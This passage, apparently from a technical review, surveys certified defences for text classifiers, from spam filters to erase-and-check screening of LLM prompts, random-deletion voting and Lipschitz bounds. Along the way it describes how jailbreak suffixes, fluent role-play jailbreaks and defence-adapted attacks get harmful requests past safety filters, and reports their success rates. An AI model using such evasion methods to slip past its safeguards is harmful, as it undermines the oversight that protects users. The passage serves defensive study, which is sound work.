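The last attack in the table defeats both protected filters completely with a single edit, because they depend entirely on "free". Plain naive Bayes also treats the absence of good words as suspicious. In worst-case training, the defender can add such edits to the attack set, but must then prepare for more attacks. A monotonic filter has no defence against these edits, even if the spammer makes only one.

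A defender can combine the two assumptions by allowing unlimited insertions and at most K deletions. If all the weights are non-negative, only deletions help the spammer, and his best choice is to remove the K words with the largest weights. Requiring non-negative weights adds only linear constraints to Globerson and Roweis's quadratic program, so it remains solvable. The resulting filter would spread its evidence over many spam words, so disguising a few wouldn't be enough to evade it. The toy filter can't do this because it has only one spam word.

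## Guarantees from erasing up to k tokens

A monotonic filter is safe against added words only because it ignores every word that counts in a message's favour. A classifier that screens prompts for a language model can't reasonably ignore those words, since a few extra words can completely change what a request means. Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, gives any classifier, monotonic or not, a guarantee against attacks that insert at most k tokens. It runs the classifier on both the prompt and shortened versions of it.

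### One of the shortened prompts is the original

The defender needs a safety filter, a classifier that labels a text harmful or harmless. In the simplest version, she assumes that the attacker adds tokens only at the end of his prompt, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received, and reject the prompt if the filter flags it as harmful.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Reject the prompt if the filter flags this text.
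3. Keep erasing one more token and checking again, until k tokens are gone.
4. Accept the prompt if the filter has flagged none of these texts.

Suppose an attacker adds three nonsense words to a request for a fake bank email, each word is one token, and k = 4.

| Tokens erased | Text that the filter checks | Filter's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Write a fake bank email lamp seven whereby | harmless |
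| 1 | Write a fake bank email lamp seven | harmless |
| 2 | Write a fake bank email lamp | harmless |
| 3 | Write a fake bank email | harmful |

The nonsense words fool the filter three times, but the fourth check is enough to reject the prompt.

If the attacker adds m tokens to the end of a harmful prompt P, and m is at most k, then erasing the last m tokens leaves exactly P. If the filter flags P, the defender rejects the attacked prompt. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the filter and chooses the best possible tokens, because P contains none of them.

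A language model used as a filter may give different answers to the same question, so the general statement is about probabilities. For every added text a of at most k tokens,

$$\Pr[\text{reject } P + a] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

The same inequality holds for the average over a set of harmful prompts. The defender can therefore find her certified detection rate by measuring how often the filter flags unedited harmful prompts, without simulating any attacks.

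The proof assumes that erasing whole tokens can restore the original text. An attacker who attaches letters to the last word may change how the software splits that word into tokens, and then no erasure can restore the original. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that even an extra space before a suffix can change the split significantly.

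### The certified detection rates

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One was Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and to choose "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete. It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public collection. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they trained on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. It flagged all 120 harmful prompts they had held back for testing.

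Erase-and-check's certified detection rates on these prompts are therefore also 92% and 100%, whatever tokens the attacker adds within the limit. For comparison, Kumar and colleagues cite an attack whose 20-token suffixes cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on harmful prompts to 16%.

The 100% is uncertain because it comes from only 120 prompts. A filter that catches 97.5% of harmful prompts would catch all 120 about one time in 20. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts, and most are short, blunt requests of about 15 tokens.

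### How many times the filter runs

The proof also works for insertions elsewhere in the prompt. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere, the defender erases every block of up to k tokens. If he may scatter his tokens, she erases every set of up to k tokens. Either way, one of the erasures removes exactly what he added. For a received prompt of n tokens, the filter runs at most k + 1 times for suffixes, 1 + kn − k(k − 1)/2 times for one block, and once for each set of at most k tokens for scattered insertions. The table gives these numbers for a prompt of 20 tokens.

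| Edit limit k | At the end | One block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 211 |
| 4 | 5 | 75 | 6,196 |
| 6 | 7 | 106 | 60,460 |

*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) criticizes erase-and-check for requiring exponential computation. That criticism is fair for scattered insertions, but a defender who expects only suffixes can handle suffixes of up to 20 tokens with 21 runs of the filter.

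Kumar and colleagues timed the scattered version on harmless prompts, with DistilBERT as the filter.

| Edit limit k | Seconds per prompt | Harmless prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 100% |
| 4 | 4.59 | 100% |
| 6 | 28.11 | 99.2% |

Half a minute is a long wait for a chatbot to start answering, and these prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. With k = 6, the filter runs up to 6,476 times on a 14-token prompt and up to 85 billion times on a 200-token prompt. The timings imply roughly 3 milliseconds per run, so 85 billion runs would take about eight years.

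The timings for a single block are also a poor guide to longer prompts. They rose from 0.28 seconds at k = 10 to 0.30 at k = 20 and stayed there at k = 30. A 14-token prompt has no block of 20 tokens to erase, so the higher limits added hardly any work. For a prompt of 200 tokens, going from k = 10 to k = 30 raises the number of runs from 1,956 to 5,566.

Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower than DistilBERT on single blocks. Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 2 only up to k = 12 for single blocks and k = 3 for scattered tokens. They also extended the method to attackers who insert several separate blocks, but allowing a second block roughly squares the number of erasures.

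### What a higher limit costs

With erase-and-check and a given filter, raising the limit k from 2 to 20 doesn't change the certified detection rate, because k doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the inequality. The actual detection rate can rise but not fall, since the defender still checks all the same texts and some new ones. In worst-case training, by contrast, a defender who prepares for more edits has to give up more of her evidence.

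The higher limit requires more computation, as above, and causes more false alarms. The defender rejects a harmless prompt if the filter wrongly flags any of its shortened versions, so each extra check adds a chance of error. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless text in 1,000, independently each time. With k = 6, the defender would reject a harmless 20-token prompt 0.7% of the time if she erases only suffixes, 10% of the time if she erases single blocks, and practically every time if she erases scattered tokens.

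The measured results are much better than that. With thousands of checks per prompt, DistilBERT raised a false alarm on one harmless prompt out of 120. Its errors are correlated because the shortened versions of a prompt resemble each other. Kumar and colleagues had also included shortened harmless prompts, labelled harmless, in its training data. Llama 2 had no such training. For suffixes with k = 20, erase-and-check still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2, compared with 98% with DistilBERT, but Llama 2's accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when Kumar and colleagues moved from suffixes to blocks.

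A high limit on erased tokens can weaken the guarantee indirectly. If it causes too many false alarms, the defender may make her filter less sensitive, which lowers the certified detection rate.

Some false alarms would remain even with a perfect filter. If the filter correctly flags "How do I build a bomb", erase-and-check has to reject "How do I build a bomb shelter" whenever k is at least 1. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, erase-and-check also has to reject "Tell me how not to poison my dog". Chen and colleagues point out that 20 added tokens are enough to make a harmful request harmless, for instance by telling the model to refuse and explain the danger, but the certificate still requires the defender to reject the resulting prompt.

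Limiting the number of insertions reduces this problem. If the defender allowed any number of scattered insertions, erase-and-check would become a monotonic classifier, and she would have to reject any long article that happened to contain the words of a harmful request in the right order.

Training the classifier on shortened harmless prompts reduces these false alarms but may weaken the guarantee. For example, erasing tokens from a harmless question about bomb shelters can leave a question about bombs, which may then be labelled harmless in the training data.

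### Checking only some of the erasures

Kumar and colleagues offer three faster versions, but all of them lose the certificate because the defender may skip the one erasure that restores the original prompt. They tested these versions with DistilBERT as the filter, against suffixes of up to 20 tokens from GCG, an automated attack that improves a suffix by repeatedly replacing single tokens. Without erasures, a 12-token suffix was enough to get every harmful prompt past the filter.

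RandEC checks the received prompt and a random sample of the shortened ones. With k = 20 and a sample of 30%, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts and took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. A sample of that size includes the exact original only 30% of the time, so the filter must usually have flagged some other shortened version. Perhaps erasing part of the suffix was enough to break the attack, or the request was still recognizably harmful without its last word or two. GCG had optimized its suffixes only to fool the filter on the complete prompt, so an attacker who also made the partly erased versions look harmless could lower the detection rate, in the worst case to about 30%.

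GreedyEC works in rounds, each time erasing the token whose removal most raises the filter's harmfulness score. With nine rounds, it detected over 94% of attacked prompts in less than 0.06 seconds per prompt. For a prompt of 34 tokens, nine rounds take about 270 runs of the filter, while there are more than 50 million ways to erase nine tokens. The defender doesn't have to guess where the attacker's tokens are, but like any greedy search, GreedyEC can miss the right combination. It also searches harmless prompts for the erasures that make them score as most harmful, and it rejected just under 4% of these prompts. RandEC can't raise more false alarms than full erase-and-check, since it checks fewer texts.

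The third version, GradEC, gives every token a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to make the text look more harmful. After each step, it rounds the weights, erases the tokens with weight 0, and runs the filter on the rest. GradEC needs access to the filter's internal calculations. It did worst of the three, detecting 76% of attacked prompts after 100 steps.

### Why a single flag is enough

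The guarantee prevents an attacker from disguising a harmful prompt as harmless, but not from making a harmless prompt look harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that nobody would want to do the second, because users gain nothing by having their own harmless requests rejected.

This allows the defender to reject a prompt on a single flag. Certified defences for images usually classify many altered copies of an input and take a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues worked out that, with k = 20, a majority vote here could guarantee detection only for suffixes of up to 10 tokens, because a longer suffix leaves some of the attacker's tokens in most of the copies being classified. Often it would guarantee less, since a harmful request soon stops looking harmful as it loses its own words.

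The argument is weaker when other people supply part of the prompt. Someone who wants an email assistant to ignore a message could add a harmful phrase to it, and erase-and-check offers no protection against that.

### When the filter is wrong about the original

The certificate covers a harmful prompt only if the filter recognizes the unedited version, which excludes the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 missed. An attacker can also look for such a prompt deliberately by writing the request as a story or a role-play from the start, which leaves no added text to erase.

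Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this case on six recent open-weight models. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. On average, 13.33% succeeded without a defence. With erase-and-check, 13.16% succeeded, whether the defender erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Erasing 50% removed 198 tokens on average.

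Pratap and colleagues' figures for individual models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek's model refused all 100 jailbreaks without a defence but complied with 11% under erase-and-check. Erase-and-check can only reject prompts, so it can't make a model more compliant. Variation in the model's answers or a difference in implementation might explain the result. At one point they describe erase-and-check as taking a majority vote, which it doesn't.

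*AISafetyLab* (2025) likewise found erase-and-check effective only against attacks that rely on unreadable text. Other tests are more favourable. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) used PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. They also ran a version of PAIR adapted to target the defended system, and measured how well each model followed 541 harmless instructions.

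| Model | PAIR succeeds, no defence | PAIR succeeds, erase-and-check | Adapted PAIR succeeds | Harmless instructions followed, no defence | Harmless instructions followed, erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 6% | 12% | 38.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 2 | 12% | 2% | 2% | 36.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32% | 6% | 6% | 61.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 8% | 10% | 63.2% | 47.2% |

So a filter can often catch fluent attacks too, although no theorem guarantees this. Erase-and-check did less well against AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, and 37% of attempts on Vicuna still succeeded.

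Erase-and-check also did well on the benchmark *JailbreakBench*, with k = 20 and Llama Guard, a model built to screen prompts, as the filter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR succeeded at most 2% of the time on any of four models, and that an attack combining a handwritten prompt with a random search for added text succeeded 8% to 25% of the time. *SecurityLingua* (2025) lists the same figures for three of the models, with an average of 4% over all attacks. But *JailbreakBench* (2024) reused attacks that had worked on undefended models, and warns that attacks adapted to the defence might succeed more often.

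Results differ most on harmless prompts. *JailbreakBench* found no substantial increase in refusals on 100 harmless requests, a test it calls a simple sanity check. In the results of Lin and colleagues, the models followed between a quarter and a half fewer harmless instructions. They attribute this to disruption of the prompt, but erase-and-check only labels a prompt without changing it, so false alarms would have to account for the whole loss. The false alarm rate would then be far above the 2% to 3% that Kumar and colleagues measured for suffixes. Lin and colleagues were also promoting a rival defence. However, Kumar and colleagues measured false alarms only on simple questions of at most 33 tokens, and longer instructions give the filter more chances to make a mistake when the defender erases blocks or scattered tokens.

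## Guarantees from random deletion and from bounds on the model

RandEC checks only a random sample of erasures, so it has no certificate. Random erasures can still give one if the defender erases most of the text every time and takes a vote among the results. This certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the text, and covering more edits doesn't require more runs of the classifier. A defender can also use the classifier's inner workings to get a certificate, either by limiting how far one edit can move the score or by calculating a range that contains the score after every permitted substitution.

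### A vote among thinned copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, describe a classifier that works as follows:

1. Delete each token of the text independently with the same high probability, such as 95%.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on what is left.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh deletions, and give the text the label that gets the most votes.

Suppose a spam message has 200 words and the deletion probability is 95%, so each copy keeps about 10 words. A spammer who replaces 13 words can only affect copies that keep at least one replacement. The probability that a copy loses all 13 is 0.95¹³, or about 0.513, so just over half of the copies are the same as they would have been without the attack.

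Suppose also that 99% of the copies of the original message get the label spam. In the worst case, the other 1% all belong to the 51.3% that the attack doesn't touch. Then 50.3% of the copies are both untouched and labelled spam, so spam keeps its majority whatever the spammer writes in place of the 13 words. If he replaces 14 words, only 48.8% of the copies are untouched, so the proof fails.

In general, let μ be the winning label's share of the votes, ν the share it needs to win, and p the deletion probability. After r edits the label still has at least μ − 1 + pʳ of the votes. The certified radius is the largest r for which this is at least ν:

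$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With μ = 0.99, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.95, this is log 0.51 / log 0.95 = 13.1, which rounds down to 13.

Insertions and deletions change the length of the text, which makes the two sets of copies harder to match up. The proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order. Any remainder made of these tokens can come from either text. Huang and colleagues show that the formula holds for every mixture of up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions, so r is a Levenshtein distance. The proof doesn't count other ways the two texts could thin to the same remainder, so the classifier may withstand more edits than the number certified.

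The proof holds for any classifier that produces the votes. But in practice, the defender has to train the classifier on texts with most of their words deleted, because ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such texts.

She also can't calculate the exact vote share, since a text of 200 words has 2²⁰⁰ possible deletions. She estimates it from a sample and puts a cautious lower bound in the formula. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which she sets in advance. In the later experiments on text, that chance was 5%, and each text needed 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the vote share. By comparison, erase-and-check would need about 190 billion runs to rule out six scattered insertions in a 228-word email.

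### How the deletion rate limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited number of edits, because the untouched copies must make up at least half of the total. The largest possible radius under majority voting is log 0.5 / log p, rounded down, so the defender can increase it only by raising the deletion probability p.

Huang and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy in malware detection, where the text is a program file and an edit changes, adds or removes one byte. The table lists their results on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs, and adds the largest possible radius.

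| Deletion rate | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | none | none | 98.9% |
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 95% | 13 | 13 | 97.8% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The median radius is at or just below its maximum in every row, so the votes were nearly unanimous and only the deletion rate limited the radius. Deleting 99.5% of each file lowered accuracy by just over two points, but deleting 99.9% lowered it by 15. Accuracy was more sensitive to deletion on a second collection, VTFeed, where it fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97% and to 86.9% at 99%.

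A radius of 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in Sleipnir2, but it is large enough to matter because malware detectors often rely on short byte sequences. When Huang and colleagues ran a standard set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Their own classifier had a certified accuracy of 91% at a distance of 128 bytes, which means that 91% of the test files were labelled correctly and had a proof that no attack of that size would change the label.

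The limit on the radius also helps check other claims. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to prompts for Llama 3, hiding random tokens from the model instead of deleting them. It reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the tokens. This can't be right, because a single substituted token appears in 70% of the copies, and a proof that assumes nothing about the classifier has to allow for all those votes changing. The condition stated in the paper's theorem is weaker than the one derived in its proof.

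A defender can certify more edits to malicious texts, without raising the deletion rate, by no longer requiring a majority of votes to label a text malicious. At a deletion rate of 95%, a malicious text with 99% of its votes for "malicious" has a radius of 54 if she requires only 5% of the votes, instead of 13 if she requires a majority. With the lower threshold, a harmless text with 99% of its votes for "harmless" has a radius of zero, but attackers rarely try to get harmless texts labelled malicious. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware from 137 bytes to as much as 582 by adjusting the threshold, with no loss of accuracy.

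### When the attacker can only add words

The radius can be much larger if the attacker is limited to certain kinds of edit. For the same spam message, the deletion rate p is 95% and the label spam gets 99% of the votes. If the spammer only adds r words, all of them are deleted in a share pʳ of the copies. Those copies are random thinnings of the original, and 99% of such thinnings are labeled spam. Spam therefore keeps at least 0.99 × pʳ of the votes, which is more than half if the spammer adds at most 13 words.

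If the attacker removes r words instead, every copy of the shortened message is a possible copy of the original with those r words deleted. These make up a share pʳ of the original's copies. Even if all the harmless votes came from them, the harmless share for the shortened message would be at most 0.01 / pʳ. This bound stays below half if he removes 76 words or fewer.

The limits for added and removed words swap when the defender starts from a message she has received and asks what the original could have been. If the spammer only adds words, the original is the received message with some words removed. If 99% of the votes on the received message are for "harmless", the classifier would still call it harmless with any 76 words removed, so nobody made it by adding 76 words or fewer to a message that the classifier would have blocked.

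| Edits the attacker may use | Edits he can make to a known original | Edits he can have made to a received message |
|---|---|---|
| Adding words | 13 | 76 |
| Removing words | 76 | 13 |
| Adding and removing words | 13 | 13 |
| Substituting words, with or without other edits | 13 | 13 |

A spammer who adds 20 words to a blocked message may get it delivered, but he can't do so with 99% of the votes. A harmless verdict by a wide margin is therefore better evidence than one by a narrow margin.

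### From program files to news and email

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, applied random deletion to ordinary text, deleting whole words. They also changed the formula to compare the winning label's share of the votes with the runner-up's instead of with a fixed threshold. This can help a great deal when there are many labels, though it makes no difference when there are only two. For example, if one news topic gets 60% of the votes and the next gets 10%, then at a deletion rate of 95% the new formula certifies five edits, while a threshold of one half would certify only two.

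The votes came from RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. The collections cover news topics (AG-News), film reviews (IMDB), email (Spam-assassin) and unreliable news (LUN and SatNews). The table shows the best result from three deletion rates for each collection.

| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, no deletion | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
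|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

The email result is the most impressive, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 points even though each vote used about 23 of an email's 228 words. Spam apparently repeats its message so often that a tenth of it is usually enough to identify it. In one example, an automated attack called Clare got a spam message past an unprotected classifier by inserting two words. CERT-ED labelled the altered message as spam with a certified radius of three.

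Film reviews lost the most accuracy, and their votes were much closer. A median radius of two implies that only about 70% to 77% of the copies of a typical review agreed. Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is favourable. This is a problem for any certificate that allows arbitrary edits. The same team had pointed out in the malware paper that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are both one word away from "He likes cat". A classifier certified for one edit to "He likes cat" must give both the same label, so it has to be wrong about one of them.

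Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, an earlier method that hides random words and certifies only substitutions, so its guarantee no longer holds if an attacker inserts a single word. CERT-ED was more accurate on the four collections with longer texts, and its median radius was the same or larger on all five. It was also about three times as fast. On SatNews, it certified up to 10¹⁰ times as many altered texts at the same accuracy, but almost all of those texts are gibberish, so the figure overstates the benefit. Six words is also fewer than the 10 to 34 that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically changed to get past their filters.

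Some certificates cover less than they appear to. According to Huang and colleagues, a rival method called Text-CRS, which is presented as certifying insertions and deletions, certifies no edits for a text of more than two words. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for large language models, counts only modified tokens in a text of fixed length, so it gives no guarantee against added tokens.

Random deletion suits long emails better than short prompts. The harmful requests that Kumar and colleagues used had about 15 tokens. Deleting 80% of the tokens leaves about three, which may be too few to recognize the request, and certifies at most three edits. Erase-and-check suits short prompts better than long emails, because it needs few runs on a short prompt and keeps most of the words.

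The choice of unit also matters for random deletion. In their malware work, Huang and colleagues also deleted whole machine instructions instead of bytes, so that changing one instruction counts as one edit. An email provider could similarly delete whole paragraphs, so that a hidden paragraph would count as a single insertion. But with a deletion rate of 90%, 59% of the copies of a five-paragraph email would be empty.

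### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate is a compromise between long and short texts. At 90%, an email of 1,000 words still has 100 words in each copy, many more than the classifier needs, while an email of 50 words has only five. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length of the text. For a text of n words it is

$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{c}{n}\right)$$

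where c is roughly the number of words that the fixed rate would leave in a text of average length. Every text longer than average is thinned to about c words, and shorter texts use the minimum rate.

Suppose the average email has 228 words and the minimum rate is 90%, so c is 22. In a 1,000-word email, the defender deletes 97.8% of the words. A unanimous vote then certifies 31 substitutions instead of six.

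Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they change the length of the text and with it the deletion rate. The same remainder can then be more likely to come from one text than from the other, and how much more likely depends on the number of words it contains. Huang and colleagues work out which pattern of votes for and against the attacker would help him most, given these differences, and bound the result. Their program then tries every way of dividing r edits into insertions, deletions and substitutions, and raises r until one of these combinations could change the label.

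A refined version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep in texts from each group. The tests of both versions used IMDB, LUN, SpamAssassin and Yelp reviews with five possible ratings. Compared with a fixed deletion rate, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average, and accuracy without an attack fell by at most two points. The gains were largest for long texts, and the results were mixed for the shorter half of the Yelp reviews.

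### Limiting what one edit can do to the score

Random deletion needs thousands of runs because it treats the classifier as a black box. If the defender knows that one edit can change the classifier's score by at most G, she can certify a text after a single run. To find how many edits the certificate covers, she divides the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold, by G and rounds down.

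In the toy spam filter, for example, the message that contains only "free" has odds of about 55 to 1 of being spam, and each added good word divides the odds by 19. In logarithms, the margin is 4.0 and each good word subtracts 2.9, so the radius is one. This is exact, because the filter still blocks the message with one good word and delivers it with two.

G is called a Lipschitz constant. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A defender can therefore calculate G for a neural network by finding a constant for each layer and multiplying them.

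*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) made this work for text with a method called LipsLev. Edit distance compares texts, but the inner layers of a network hold lists of vectors, which are rows of numbers. LipsLev therefore uses a distance in which an inserted or deleted vector counts by its size, and a replaced vector counts by the size of the difference between the old and new vectors. When each character is represented by a row of 0s with a single 1, this distance can be made to equal the ordinary Levenshtein distance.

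The bound for the first layer is then the size of the largest character vector or of the largest difference between two character vectors, whichever is greater. For a convolutional layer, the bound is the sum of the sizes of the weights at each position in the window, since one character appears in several windows. The last factor depends on how much the final weights for the two labels differ.

Multiplying worst cases gives a very cautious result. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, ordinary training produced networks with constants from 129 to 2,850, and LipsLev could not certify any of the sentences. Adding a light penalty for large constants left the networks accurate but with almost no certificates, while networks trained with a heavy penalty came close to giving every sentence the same label, which is perfectly robust but useless. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead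 divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the constant of the whole network at 1 or less.

The next table shows how many texts each method both labeled correctly and certified. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes a single character. "Exhaustive test" means running the network on every text one edit away, which gives the exact answer. For each collection, the table uses the version of the network that was most accurate without an attack.

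| Collection | Accuracy, no attack | Exhaustive test, 1 edit | Interval bounds, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% | 0.73% |
| Fake-News | 100% | 86.67% | 85.33% | 85.33% | 68.67% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second per AG-News text, while the exhaustive test took 29 seconds. On Fake-News, which has much longer texts, the exhaustive test took 16 minutes, so the Fake-News figures come from only 50 articles. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

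LipsLev is fast, but on AG-News it failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were safe against one edit. Its network was also far less accurate than CERT-ED, which labelled 93% of AG-News correctly and typically certified texts against edits to two whole words. Part of that difference comes from LipsLev using a small network that reads single characters, whereas CERT-ED uses a pretrained language model.

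LipsLev doesn't yet work for transformers, the type of network behind RoBERTa and nearly all large language models. A transformer's Lipschitz constant has no upper limit unless the designer changes the architecture. Transformers also read text as tokens, and changing one character can change how the text is split into tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, still describes LipsLev as a first step in applying them to language.

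### Enclosing every permitted substitution

Interval bounds are an older approach. Suppose a classifier represents "free" by the numbers (0.1, 0.2) and its synonym "gratis" by (0.5, 0.6), and the attacker may use either. The defender records the range of each number, 0.1 to 0.5 for the first number and 0.2 to 0.6 for the second. These ranges form a box that contains both words. The defender then calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer could produce from anything in the box. If the final range lies on one side of the threshold, no permitted substitution can change the label.

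The box also contains combinations that don't correspond to any word. Suppose the score is twice the first number, minus the second, plus 0.1, and the filter blocks positive scores. "Free" scores 0.1 and "gratis" scores 0.5, so the filter blocks both. But the lowest score in the box is 2 × 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3, so the defender can't use the box to prove that both are blocked. In a deep network, each layer can widen the gap between the lowest score in the box and the lowest score of an actual word.

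Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues used these bounds in 2019 to certify classifiers against synonym substitutions. The method restricts which words an attacker can substitute, but it doesn't need to limit the number of edits, because every word can have its own box at the same time. If each word in a 100-word text has eight synonyms, one calculation covers about 2.7 × 10⁹⁵ texts.

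The method fails without a short list of synonyms. If any character can replace any other, the box at each position has to contain the whole alphabet, and together the boxes contain every text of that length. Also in 2019, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this problem for typing errors by running the first layers on every text with one error and drawing the box around the results. They allowed only mistakes involving neighbouring keys, so an AG-News text had at most 722 variants. With arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters, the maximum is 85,686, and the method becomes slower than the exhaustive test it was meant to replace.

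The boxes also assume a text of fixed length, which makes insertions and deletions hard to handle. A later method, ARC, lets the defender specify the transformations, including insertions and deletions. Huang and colleagues note that ARC is feasible only for small sets of transformations and works only for one kind of recurrent network.

Training a network to have narrow intervals also lowers its accuracy. In tests reported in *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), a convolutional network trained this way labelled 81.7% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 89.7% for ordinary training. *S-GBT* proposes an alternative that is closer to LipsLev. The method limits how steeply the output can change as the numbers representing a word change, and how quickly that steepness can change. Together, the two limits bound the effect of any synonym.

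The reported "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a collection of questions from Yahoo is the share of correctly labelled texts whose labels did not change under one particular attack, not the share with a proof. The network labelled 63.3% of all the texts correctly, so about 57% were both correctly labelled and unaffected by the attack. The method handles only substitutions so far.

### Choosing between the three

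| | Random deletion | LipsLev | Interval bounds with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits covered | Insertions, deletions, substitutions | Insertions, deletions, substitutions | Substitutions from a fixed list |
| Unit in the text experiments | Word | Character | Word |
| Suitable classifiers | Any, after training on thinned texts | Convolutional networks | Networks that can process ranges |
| Cost per text | 5,000 runs in the experiments | One run | One calculation with ranges |
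| Type of guarantee | Statistical | Certain | Certain |
| Size of attack covered | Median of 2 to 8 words | One or two characters for some texts | Any number of listed substitutions |

For an email filter, random deletion is the most useful of the three, because it covers the attacks that spammers use. Appending "meeting" to a message counts as one edit for CERT-ED but eight for LipsLev, far more than the two characters certified in its main experiments. Interval bounds for synonyms don't cover appended words, and they cover the spelling "f-r-e-e" only if the defender put it on her list of substitutions.

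## What fails when the attacker exceeds the limit

Suppose a defender assumes that the spammer adds at most k words, with k set to three. The spammer can add four, or he can disguise "free" so that the filter no longer recognizes it, which isn't an addition. He can also rewrite the whole message, which the defender would count as dozens of edits, though the spammer may think of it as one change. Raising k helps with the fourth word but not with the disguise, and it helps with the rewriting only if k is impractically large.

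Whether an attacker exceeds the limit also depends on the unit of counting. Replacing "cash" with "money" is one edit in words and five in characters, so it is within a limit of three words but exceeds a limit of three characters.

No sensible limit works for a rewritten message. The paraphrase "We will send you a watch at no cost" shares only the word "watch" with the spam message "Get your free watch today" and is eight word edits away from it. With eight edits, the spammer could also turn the original five words into any other text of up to eight words, so a classifier certified for eight edits to this message would have to label every text of eight words or fewer as spam.

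Some defences limit the kind of edit much more tightly than the number. *SAFER* (2020) certifies a text against an attacker who replaces at most R words, each with a synonym from a fixed table. R can be as large as the number of words in the text, but the certificate doesn't cover an attacker who appends even one word.

### The Bayesian filter with too low a limit

In the toy filter, suppose a spammer starts with "free" and adds all three good words, so the defender receives a message with all four words. She still believes that every spammer adds as many good words as the limit permits, or all that are left if there are fewer. Her sum over possible originals then depends on k as follows.

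| Possible originals | Combined share of spam | Weight if k = 1 | Weight if k = 2 | Weight if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" alone | 0.6859 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "free" and one good word | 0.1083 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "free" and two good words | 0.0057 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "free" and all three | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.0058 | 0.1141 | 0.8000 |
| Spam probability | | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

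The true original is "free" alone, which gets zero weight under both of the lower limits. With k = 1 the defender misses the spam. With k = 2 she blocks it, but she wrongly attributes it to a spammer who started with "free" and one good word. Those originals are common enough in spam to outweigh the 0.0125 on the legitimate side.

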